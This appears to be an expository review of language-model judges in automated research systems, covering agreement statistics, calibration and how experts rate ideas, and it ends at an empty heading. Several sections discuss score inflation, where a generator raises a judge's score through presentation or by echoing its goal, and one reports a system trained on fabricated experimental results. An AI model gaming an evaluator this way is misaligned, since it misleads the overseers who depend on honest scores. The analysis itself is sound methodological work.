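# Language-model judges in automated research: agreement, calibration and score inflation from persuasive writing

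## What does a language-model judge do inside an automated research loop?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Research groups now chain these models into systems that do scientific work, most often in machine learning and mathematics, where an experiment needs little more than a computer. One model suggests ideas, another writes and runs code, and a third drafts the paper. These systems produce more than people can read, so many of them use another language model, called the judge, to grade the work. The generator is the model or agent whose work the judge grades. An automated research loop is a system that repeatedly proposes, carries out, scores and selects research work with little human input. The loop uses a score, called its fitness function, to decide which candidates to keep. The term comes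 from evolutionary computing, where programs compete and the better ones become parents of the next generation.

### One turn of the loop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that covers the whole path from idea to reviewed paper. In one version, each turn of the loop begins with a batch of new ideas, each a variation on ideas already in an archive. Every idea comes with a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the generator's own scores out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of published papers and discards ideas too close to existing work.

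In the more open-ended version, a model then writes an experiment plan and a Python script, which the system runs. If the script crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy. If it finishes, a second model that can read images inspects the plots, and the attempt also counts as buggy if a label is unclear or a legend is missing. Another model (GPT-4o) picks which of the remaining attempts to extend, based on the performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The work has four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next. After the last stage, the system writes the paper and passes it to an "Automated Reviewer" for a grade.

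The final grade is the last of many verdicts, and the earlier ones have already shaped the work being graded. Some of these verdicts also mix substance with presentation. Substance is what a piece of work claims and shows: its idea, method, code and results. Presentation is how the work is worded, laid out and explained, which can change while the substance stays the same. A missing legend is a fault of presentation, yet in this system it can send a sound experiment back for repair.

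### Scores from a program and scores from a judge

Some automated research loops don't need a language-model judge. In Google DeepMind's system, announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose computer programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. A person supplies the instructions, a first program and the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system builds a prompt using a database of earlier programs, the models return modified code, and the evaluator compiles, scores and ranks it. Only correct programs near the top of the ranking enter the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator a "fitness function", and it is ordinary code. One result was a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications, fewer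 than the method Strassen published in 1969 requires, and anyone can verify it by counting the multiplications and checking the answer.

Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, works on the same principle. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and every version trains for exactly five minutes. Garry's List reports a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The fitness function is a single measurement, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better. According to the blog techntrek (2026), the agent can change only the training file and has no access to the data preparation or evaluation code. Persuasive comments in the training file would not change the score.

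An evaluator program can still measure the wrong thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. A poor evaluator will consistently reward poor programs, but it will not score the same program higher because somebody described it better.

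For much of research, no such evaluator exists. No program can measure whether a hypothesis is worth a year's work or whether a paper adds to its field, so designers turn to a language-model judge. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 runnable research systems and asked what does the checking in each. Nine ran a closed loop, but only one of those had a check inside the loop that external evidence had validated, and that system predates language-model agents. The two people who classified the systems agreed less about autonomy than about plainer matters such as released code, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that few loops have an evaluator as reliable as AlphaEvolve's.

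### Forms of verdict

In pointwise judging the judge sees one item at a time and returns a number.

> Idea A: 6 out of 10.  
> Idea B: 5 out of 10.

The judge's scores are easy to store, average and compare with last month's, but the averages and comparisons are valid only if a 6 means the same thing each time.

Pairwise judging doesn't need that assumption, because the judge only has to choose between two items shown together. In *EvoSci*, Xiong, Ren and Xiong (2026) told their judge that a top AI conference had accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other, and asked it to pick the accepted one.

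> Question: which idea did the conference accept, A or B?  
> Verdict: A.

A rubric lists the criteria the judge has to consider, often with a separate mark for each, and can accompany either format. The Automated Reviewer of Lu and colleagues follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and marks soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall score from 1 to 10.

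> Soundness 3, presentation 4, contribution 2 (each out of 4).  
> Overall: 5 out of 10.

Conferences have good reason to want readable papers, and presentation is an official criterion here. A loop that selects on the overall score therefore selects partly on readability.

A tournament turns many pairwise verdicts into a ranking, usually by the Elo method that chess federations use for players. Every item holds a rating. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of game-playing agents, writes out the update that follows each match. For items i and j with ratings r_i and r_j, the expected result for i is

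E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)),

and after the match r_i rises by K × (s − E), where s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Item j loses what i gains. With K = 32, two new ideas that start level give this:

> Before: A 1200, B 1200; the judge prefers A.  
> After: A 1216, B 1184.

The expected result was one half, so A gained half of K. A would have gained very little by beating a much lower-rated idea, but about 29 points by beating one rated 400 points above it, because its expected result would then have been only 1/11.

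*EvoScientist* (2026) describes a research system that ranks its ideas by tournament, and argues that a tournament can produce a stable ranking from noisy verdicts without first calibrating an absolute scale. Repeated matches do average out random errors, but they don't remove a consistent bias. If the judge favours, for example, the longer or more confident proposal in every match, the ratings will reflect that bias as well as quality. The ratings are also purely relative. An idea at the top of a weak field gets a high rating, and the average rating in a closed pool stays at its starting value however good or bad the ideas are.

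### Filter, reward, yardstick

The simplest job for a judge is to filter ideas, since running every experiment would cost too much. *EvoScientist* scores its candidates on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity in an Elo tournament. Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses to working scientists, does the same on a larger scale. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, and a ranking agent matches hypotheses against each other, sometimes through a simulated scientific debate. A second agent looks for recurring faults in the tournament and adjusts its reviews to address them, while a third keeps refining the hypotheses. The ranking guides how the system uses its computing time and how scientists use their own time. It shows scientists which proposals the system judges best, although experts can add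 their own reviews.

A judge has more influence when its scores train the generator. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built two models for this purpose in *CycleResearcher*. They trained CycleReviewer, the judge, on reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. CycleResearcher, the generator, wrote three papers for each of several thousand reference lists. CycleReviewer simulated a panel of reviewers for each paper and averaged their scores. From each set of three, the highest-scoring paper became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. Training then made the generator more likely to produce text like the preferred example and less likely to produce text like the rejected one, and the process was repeated with the adjusted model.

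The training pairs record only which paper scored higher, so a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by three points. Weng and colleagues also state openly that, to save time, they had the generator fabricate its experimental results during this training. The judge therefore could not reward a paper for a real finding, only for a plausible idea, a sensible design and a well-written account of invented numbers. They then used simulated peer review, which had supplied the training signal, to evaluate the trained system as well. Its papers scored 5.36, against 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers.

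Researchers commonly use language-model judges to measure a system's progress. Lu and colleagues had their Automated Reviewer grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with successive language models and different amounts of compute. Scores rose with newer models and more compute, so they conclude that future versions will do better. That conclusion depends on the reviewer's scores tracking quality. When they tested the reviewer against real conference decisions, it performed about as well as human reviewers. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) uses a tournament in which the judge compares each generated hypothesis with the abstract of a real published paper on the same question. The gap between their Elo ratings is a key measure of progress. The abstract gives the ratings an outside reference point, though the same judge still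 reads both texts.

EvoSci generates research ideas over many rounds and depends on language-model judges for both its search and its evaluation. In each round, a reviewer agent scores ideas for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement, and the loop keeps the clusters of concepts that led to well-scored ideas and prunes the others. Xiong and colleagues then had EvoSci and four rival systems write ten ideas on each of ten topics, and a panel of language-model reviewers graded them on an ICLR-style form. With DeepSeek-v3 as the underlying model, EvoSci averaged 4.90 and the next best system, The AI Scientist, averaged 4.68. The paper's abstract presents the 4.90 as a main result, but the score reflects language models' opinions of written proposals, in a comparison where language models also wrote the proposals and chose which lines to pursue.

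### Three terms in a score

What a gap of 0.22 points means depends on what goes into a score. A simple sum keeps the possibilities apart:

**score = substance + weight × presentation + noise**

The first term is the credit the judge gives for what the work claims and shows. The second is the quality of the presentation, multiplied by a weight for how strongly this judge responds to it. Noise is the variation in score when the same judge grades the same text again. Real judges may not simply add these terms, and clear writing may help a judge detect substance it would otherwise miss. The sum is still useful because each term corresponds to a different way that judging can fail.

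A judge can give credit through the substance term for content that is false or worthless. For example, CycleResearcher's invented results look like findings on the page. The presentation term allows score inflation, a rise in score that no gain in substance explains, because better writing alone can raise the score. The larger the term's weight, the more a generator can raise its score this way. The weight is zero for a program that only runs the code. Noise can raise a candidate's score by chance, and a loop that keeps the top scorer out of many candidates will tend to keep one that got lucky.

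Noise is the easiest of the three to reduce, since averaging shrinks it. Xiong and colleagues graded ten ideas five times using single reviews and five times using several reviews merged into one. Merging cut the variance of the scores from 0.035 to 0.018. Merging cannot remove a preference that all the reviewers share, such as favoring a certain style because they run on the same model. The test therefore measures reliability, how far a rating would repeat on another occasion, but not validity, how far the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure.

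Xiong and colleagues ran EvoSci with and without its evolutionary component, five times per topic, and the ICLR-style average was 4.364 with it and 4.334 without it. Scores rose on five of the ten topics and fell on the other five. Repeated runs on one topic had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, and noise alone could produce a gain of that size. Noise is a poor explanation for EvoSci's lead of 0.22 over The AI Scientist if the spread was similar in that comparison. The lead would then be about seven standard errors, or about three if each topic had one run instead of five. It could come from better ideas or from proposals written more to the judge's liking. EvoSci's prompts ask for a publishable title, comparisons with existing approaches and a justification of the design choices, while the rival systems used their own prompts. Both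 substance and presentation differed between systems, and we can't tell from the two averages how much each contributed.

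## How is agreement between raters measured, and how much do experts agree?

The Automated Reviewer of Lu and colleagues did about as well as human reviewers. But if two experts often reach different verdicts on the same paper, a judge can do as well as an expert and still be a poor guide to which papers are good.

### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 100 papers:

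| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 4 | 6 |
| **A rejects** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 papers, but mostly because both reject nearly everything. Each accepts 10 papers in 100. If they ignored the papers and accepted one in ten at random, both would accept 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) and both would reject 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters close:

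kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that rejected all 100 papers would agree with A on 90 of them, more than B does, but its kappa would be 0. High accuracy at a selective conference is therefore not very informative without kappa or the error rate on accepted papers. However, the agreement expected by chance depends on the acceptance rate, so kappa values from a strict venue and a lenient one are hard to compare.

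Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For A and B, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Conferences need both features because each paper goes to a different handful of reviewers.

### Scores and rankings

Plain kappa suits accept/reject labels but ignores useful information in numerical scores, because it treats 5 versus 6 as the same disagreement as 1 versus 10. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. The common quadratic version penalizes a three-point gap nine times as heavily as a one-point gap. Alpha has an ordinal version for the same purpose.

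The intraclass correlation (ICC) asks how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance among ratings of the same item)

Some versions of the ICC count a constant difference in leniency as disagreement, while others ignore it. Pearson's correlation, which most studies of peer review report, also ignores it, because it measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A judge that gave every paper three points more than a human did would have a Pearson correlation of 1 with that human. It would pick the same best paper as the human, but with a fixed pass mark it could pass papers that the human would fail.

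Rank correlation uses only the order in which raters place the items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that two raters order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If one rater's order is A, B, C, D and the other's is A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks, is 0.80 for the same two lists, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

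| Type of verdict | Suitable statistics | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Cohen's kappa for two raters; Krippendorff's alpha for more raters or missing ratings | How close a decision was |
| Ordinal scores | Weighted kappa, ordinal alpha, ICC | Whether the raters agree about the few best items |
| Rankings | Kendall's tau, Spearman's coefficient | How far apart neighbouring items are |

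### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers, a figure that *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses to check its own estimate of reviewing noise. The 2021 experiment was larger, covering 10% of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and that about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run its reviewing again.

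Those two statements are consistent with each other. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) adds that a paper rejected by one committee had roughly a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. All three figures fit an acceptance rate of about 23%. Out of 100 papers, both committees would accept 11 or 12, both would reject about 65, and they would disagree on 23. Chance agreement would be about 65% and observed agreement 77%, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Whole committees, with several reviews per paper and a senior member weighing them, therefore agreed about as well as the imaginary A and B.

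Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, revisited its data and ran a simulation in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They concluded that reviewers disagree because their assessments are subjective. On this account, competent reviewers can want different things from a paper, so more careful reading would not bring all of them to the same verdict.

The analysis by Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggests that a more selective conference would choose papers more arbitrarily. Percent agreement would not show this, because two committees that each reject nearly all papers will agree on most of them even if they accept different ones. An automated research loop that keeps one candidate in fifty is far more selective than NeurIPS, and even expert human graders might struggle to agree on which one to keep.

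### Scores from single reviewers

Individual reviewers agree less than the committee results might suggest. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same paper at ICLR 2026. The Pearson correlation was 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of reviews and 0.14 in a random sample of 60 papers (359 pairs). These scores were from before the authors replied, and reviewers often move closer to agreement in the discussion that follows.

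The reviews labelled "human" probably include some that a language model wrote. A detector classed 21% of that year's reviews as fully AI-generated, and the number of pairs in the calculation is about what all 75,800 official reviews would produce, which suggests that those reviews were not removed.

Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between reviewers' scores in ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational-linguistics conferences. The correlation was 0.21 for accepted papers and 0.41 for rejected ones, and they suggest that reviewers recognise poor papers more consistently than good ones. That may be true, but only 26 rejected papers had more than one review. The 95% interval for their correlation is therefore wide, from about 0.02 to 0.69, and includes the 0.21 found for accepted papers.

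These are correlations between raw scores. Hatzel and colleagues cite a much higher correlation, 0.55, for the 2014 NeurIPS data. Cortes and Lawrence obtained that value after an adjustment that removes some of the differences in how reviewers use the scale, such as one reviewer giving a 6 where another would give a 7. The adjustment may not explain the whole gap between the correlations, because the conferences and years also differ.

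### The same rater, weeks later

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, typically a few weeks apart. In each wave, six ideas came from a language model and one came from a published paper. The idea from the published paper appeared unchanged in both waves, and the researchers did not know that any idea would be repeated.

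In the first version of the study, with 57 researchers and 7,182 ratings, the score of the unchanged idea rose by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (P = 0.005). That analysis excluded three people whose ratings were extremely inconsistent. The revised version covered 63 researchers and 7,938 ratings and excluded nobody. The rise was then 0.44 points and not statistically significant (P = 0.121). Under eight rules for handling outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was statistically significant in only some cases.

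A separate group of 24 researchers rated all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by an average of only 0.13 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey did not cause the rise. It also gives little support to the idea that researchers' scores generally drift upwards.

There is better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. The ICC between a researcher's two scores for the unchanged idea was 0.72 in the first version and 0.59 in the revised one. This kind of ICC ignores any uniform rise in scores. According to the first version, one person's score has to change by more than 3.1 points before we can be confident the change is real.

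An ICC of 0.59 is still well above the correlations between different reviewers at ICLR. The comparison is loose, because the Duke researchers read short summaries and each rated an idea from their own field. A habitually generous rater would also look consistent in this design. Even so, the gap fits Cortes and Lawrence's account, in which much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

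The study matters for automated research because Zhang and colleagues adjusted a language-model judge to match the first-wave ratings, then used it to choose new ideas for the second wave. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44 points between the waves. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

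So the apparent gain vanished in both the first and revised versions. But the interval is wide enough to include a real gain of 0.29, partly because the correction relies on a single noisy rating per person in each round. The study doesn't prove that the adjustment failed, but it does show that a before-and-after comparison of human scores needs an unchanged item in both rounds, because otherwise higher scores could come from either better ideas or more generous raters.

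### The ceiling on a judge's agreement

Noisy human scores limit how well any judge can appear to perform. To see the limit, write one reviewer's score for a paper as

x = t + e

where t is the part that reviewers have in common and e is everything particular to this reviewer on this occasion. Two reviewers of the same paper share only t, so the correlation between their scores is

r = variance of t / (variance of t + variance of e)

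This r is the reliability of a single review. The correlation between one review and t itself is higher, because only one of the two quantities contains noise, and it works out at the square root of r. Now suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of q with t. Their correlation with a single reviewer's scores is then

q × √r

Since q cannot exceed 1, the judge's correlation with one human cannot exceed √r. If r is 0.14, even a judge that recovered the ICLR reviewers' shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.37 with an individual reviewer.

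With a ceiling of 0.37, a judge's reported correlation of 0.30 is stronger than it looks, because it implies a correlation of about 0.8 with the shared view, t. Doing better than human agreement is also easier than it sounds. A second reviewer's correlation with t is only √r, or 0.37, so any judge with a higher correlation with t will match a reviewer better than another reviewer does.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

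- The reviewers' personal errors are independent of each other and of t, and are about equally large.
- The judge's errors are independent of the personal errors of the reviewer it is compared with.
- The estimate of r comes from the same kind of papers as the judge's test. A set of accepted papers covers a narrower range of quality, which usually lowers r.

The assumption about the judge's errors can fail, for example when a reviewer had a language model write the review and the judge shares its mistakes. The correlation between the judge's and the reviewer's scores can then rise above √r without the judge being any better. In a small sample, the correlation can also exceed √r by chance.

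The term t represents what reviewers share, which is not necessarily the quality of the work. If most reviewers give extra credit for confident prose, t includes that preference. A judge could then reach the ceiling partly by rewarding presentation, and would agree closely with people without being a valid measure of quality.

### Averaging several reviewers

Averaging raises the ceiling because personal errors partly cancel while t stays the same. With k reviewers per paper, the reliability of their average is

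k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and the ceiling is again the square root. The formula gives these limits for the correlations above:

| Correlation between two reviewers | Ceiling with 1 reviewer | With 4 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (ICLR 2026, 60 papers) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.18 (ICLR 2026, all) | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.26 (ACL Rolling Review) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

ICLR papers get about four reviews each, so comparing a judge with the average review is much fairer than comparing it with a single one. If the correlation between two reviewers is 0.14, raising the highest correlation a judge could reach with the average score to 0.9 would take 27 reviewers per paper, more than any conference could supply. A study that reports a judge's correlation with "human scores" should therefore state how many people's ratings were averaged for each score, because the same judge could score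 0.30 against single reviewers and 0.50 against averages of four.

As with EvoSci's merged reviews, averaging does not remove errors that the raters share, and language models often share them.

### May a judge replace a human rater?

Kappa and correlation measure how closely raters agree, but they don't establish whether a language model agrees closely enough to replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test for this. The test needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

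The test leaves out one human at a time and compares how well the judge and that person match the remaining humans. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 5, 6 and 9, and the judge gives it 6. With the third reviewer left out, the judge's 6 is closer to the remaining scores of 5 and 6 than the 9 is, so the judge wins that item. A tie counts as a win for both. The test then compares the judge's share of wins across all the items with the left-out human's, and repeats the comparison for every human. The judge passes if it comes out ahead of at least half of the humans, after an allowance for cost and a statistical correction for running several tests.

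The allowance makes the standard easier to meet than it sounds. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because expert time costs more. A judge can do modestly worse than most of the experts and still pass, so passing shows only that it is good enough for its price.

Researchers tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results often differed between criteria within one task. For images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but did poorly on shape. A model judging research could likewise pass on clarity and fail on soundness, so each criterion needs its own test.

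The test requires the same people to rate a common set of items, but conferences don't have the same reviewers rate every paper. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For example, if the human alpha is 0.30, disagreement is 0.70 and may rise by at most 0.07, so the mixed panel's alpha must be at least 0.23.

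Language models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Success depended heavily on the task. No judge passed the test on a dataset about persuasion, where the human alpha was 0.31 and swapping in a judge cut it to between 0.01 and 0.18. One dataset of images had trusted correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

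Both tests become less reliable when human agreement is low. The original test tends to fail even good judges, because inconsistent humans make it hard to establish who matches them better. In the newer test, the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

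For pairs of interchangeable reviewers, alpha is close to the ordinary correlation. Agreement at ICLR 2026, at 0.14 to 0.18, would therefore fall below that threshold, and agreement in ACL Rolling Review, at 0.26, would only just exceed it. When agreement is too low, Omar and colleagues recommend collecting human ratings that agree better before asking whether a model can replace one of the raters.

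## How well do judges match expert opinion of research ideas and papers?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) aimed to collect more consistent expert ratings of AI safety research proposals. Each question in their benchmark, *TASTE*, shows a judge two proposals, and the correct answer is the one an experienced researcher preferred.

### Building labels that researchers share

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the proposals. The team started with 93 proposals that people had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some questions of its own. For each of the 45 final questions, or seed prompts, the model drafted 80 proposals, which language-model graders and a curating agent cut to three. That left 135 proposals of under 300 words each. Because model graders had already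 discarded the drafts they rated lowest, it was probably harder for another model to choose among the rest.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). Four of them, working alone, scored the three proposals for each prompt and stated their confidence. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs did not confer, so each could serve as a check on the other.

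Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched the other pair's only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Agreement was only 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion and 49% for all preferences after discussion. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have done more than cancel random errors. The 68% figure comes from only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way.

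The team recorded the discussions, and a language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
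| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In a short conversation, people can clear up a misreading or point out an earlier paper, but they are much less likely to change each other's expectations of a technique or views of what is important. Differences in these expectations and views account for 44% of the disagreements. They fit Cortes and Lawrence's description of reviewing, in which competent people want different things.

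The final benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. At first 166 pairs qualified, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, based on the 85 pairs that gave a clear comparison. Most pairs combine proposals from different prompts, and often no second researcher had rated both, so the team sometimes compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. Without the four proposals that appeared most often, it was about 70%.

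All these figures cover only pairs where at least one expert saw a large difference. An automated research loop also has to choose between proposals that experts would call nearly equal, and human labels for those pairs would be much less reliable.

### Nineteen models on TASTE

The models read the researchers' scoring guide, then estimated the probability that the labelling researcher had scored the first proposal higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. The 19 models averaged 52%.

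Random guessing on 92 pairs gives a score with a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 19 independent random guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's first place is therefore weak evidence of skill. More encouragingly, its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts when it could see those prompts. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 69%, although these are selected results on overlapping pairs.

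The ranking of the models is also sensitive to the prompt. Opus 5's accuracy rose from 51% to 62% when the team asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of the researcher's. Six of the ten researchers supplied all 92 labels, and one supplied 38, so a model that happened to share that person's taste would have a considerable advantage. The gap between the models as a group and the researchers' 77% is much more reliable than any ranking among the models.

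Some of the errors came from the order of the proposals. When the team showed each pair in both orders, the model's probability changed by an average of 25 percentage points for the worst model and 4 for Fable 5. Part of this was noise, since asking the worst model again in the same order moved its answer by an average of 16 points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the benchmark averages both orders. Averaging cancels a steady preference for whichever proposal comes first, but a loop that shows its judge each pair only once would leave that preference in the results.

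Showing the models the seed prompt caused a different error. According to the scoring guide, every proposal answered its prompt well enough, and raters should concentrate on the merits of the idea. When two proposals shared a prompt, the models still based 42% of their explanations on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on pairs that shared a prompt.

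There are only 18 such pairs, so 17 points is about three pairs per model. Hiding the prompt still left the models far below the researchers. Fable 5 improved from 31% to 47% on these pairs, while other researchers agreed with the labels on 82%. The result is still a warning for automated research loops, where the judge normally sees the goal given to the generator. A proposal could score higher by closely repeating that goal, whether or not the research is good.

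In a further test, five models compared the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. Their overall preferences correlated closely with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated better with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no correlation with their overall preferences. The novelty ratings apparently contained some useful information that the models gave too little weight.

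### Scientists judge ideas drawn from their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger study than TASTE, which covers one field and ten researchers. Bao, Wu and colleagues extracted the scientific puzzle behind each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They then sent each preprint author five hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

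Three judges rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the literature. None of the judges' scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists regularly used the extremes. Explicitly encouraging the judges to give extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

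The best judge's 0.35 would be a poor result if two scientists agreed much better about these hypotheses than reviewers did at ICLR 2026. If they agreed as little as those reviewers, the reliability ceiling would be about 0.4, and the best judge would be close to it.

Some of the variation is personal. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable but less novel, and were more willing to adopt them. Giving a judge the scientist's own hypotheses slightly improved its predictions in most settings, but made the Deep Research judge's predictions of novelty worse.

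The bunching of scores matters most when a loop has to pick a winner. Bao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses to which a scientist had given different ratings. The judge either scored the two hypotheses separately, with the higher score winning, or compared them directly. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the scientist agreed, first with separate scores and then with direct comparison.

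| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43 → 61 | 41 → 59 | 55 → 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 → 55 | 40 → 56 | 48 → 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 → 53 | 36 → 58 | 43 → 60 |

The 30% result is probably worse than guessing because the judge gave some pairs equal scores, not because it favoured the less novel hypothesis. A tie counts as an error because it matches neither of the scientist's possible preferences. A judge that gave equal scores on 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would be right 30% of the time. Direct comparison removes these ties and recovers a modest amount of information, but the judges' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

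The other automatic methods did no better. Three leading general-purpose reward models, which are trained to give higher scores to text that people prefer, got between 47% and 51% of the novelty pairs right. Seven measures built specifically to assess novelty, including the share of new word combinations and the distance in meaning from the background text, also performed close to chance.

Training on the scientists' own ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues adapted Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and agreement with held-out scientists on novelty pairs reached 69% for the biology version and 64% for the social science version. This is good evidence that scientists' preferences contain patterns a model can learn. But the paper's headline comparison makes the advantage over untrained judges look larger than it is, because the untrained judges in it scored each hypothesis separately.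 Deep Research, with no special training, reached 61% on novelty when it compared hypotheses directly.

Bao and colleagues also report that their models exceed the consistency of human reviewers, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from reviewers of full papers at 46 conferences. Authors rating short hypotheses about their own work might agree at a higher or lower rate, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show that the trained model is a better judge than a second scientist.

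### Novel to a model, obvious to an expert

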